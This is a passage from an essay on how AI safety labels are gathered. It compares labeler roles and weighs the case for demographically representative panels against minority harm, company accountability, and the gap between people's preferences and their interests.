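| Extend the designers' judgment | Does this answer fit the policy? | A training problem, if labelers misapply the policy | Better instructions and examples |
| Give evidence about a fact | Does the phrase sound like a funeral? | A gap in knowledge | Someone who speaks the language |
| Give evidence about opinion | Would people here want a warning? | A sampling error | A representative sample |
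| Hold authority | Should the chatbot give a warning? | A lack of legitimacy | A fairly chosen panel whose decision binds the company |

A developer can easily mix these roles by accident, for instance by screening a representative panel for agreement with its staff. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. In the clock example, a company that added Chinese labelers and then dropped them for rejecting an answer its staff had approved would be left with its original pool.

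Vague questions can also make labels hard to compare. If the instructions ask only whether the answer is "harmful", one labeler may think of the company's policy, another of how her own grandmother would react and a third of what most people would say. Recruiting a more representative pool would not fix this, because the labelers would still be answering different questions.

### The case against demographic representation

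Age, gender and ethnicity are poor substitutes for opinions when the goal is to cover a range of views, because they predict individual safety labels only weakly. Two panels with identical demographics could disagree about many answers. A developer who wants religious and secular views of a reply about grief could ask people about their beliefs and recruit on that basis. Demographics matter more when the goal is to estimate a population's average, which even a weak predictor can shift.

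Proportional representation can also fail the people who bear most of the harm. If 5% of a population belongs to a minority and a majority vote of three randomly chosen labelers decides each label, minority members will hold a majority on less than 1% of panels. A representative pool could therefore approve an insult that nearly everyone in that minority recognizes. The developer would do better to ask the minority separately, or to let a serious objection trigger a review even if most labelers see no problem.

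*Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* makes a related argument that diversity helps catch errors. In one of its examples, primate researchers had long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behavior of males, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. Women did not have to make up half of the researchers to notice it. A labeling team may likewise need only a few people who know a custom, provided that the others listen to their objections, which could be lost if the team only counted votes.

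Some decisions may properly belong to the company. Coyne argues that developers have an interest in how their chatbots speak to users, and that leaving decisions to them makes clear who is responsible for mistakes. If a public panel approved a rule that later hurt someone, the company could blame the panel. It could even advertise public control while keeping most of the power, which would make it seem to share responsibility that was still entirely its own.

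People's preferences can also be a bad guide to their interests. Kirk and colleagues give the example of users who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. A census-matched sample would measure that preference accurately, but that wouldn't show that a developer should satisfy it. Psychologists who study the harm might have better evidence, but they would have no special right to decide how much risk adults may accept.

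These objections show that matching a pool to the census solves only some problems. It would improve an estimate of how many people want a warning about clocks, but it wouldn't establish the safe dose of a drug or give the public control over a rule that the company can overturn the next day. Still, the objections don't justify using whoever happens to be available. If a company wants to know what Singaporeans find offensive, its own staff are probably a worse sample than a pool matched to the census. The argument for company control also works less well for people who never agreed to use the product, like the grandparent whose family bought the robot.
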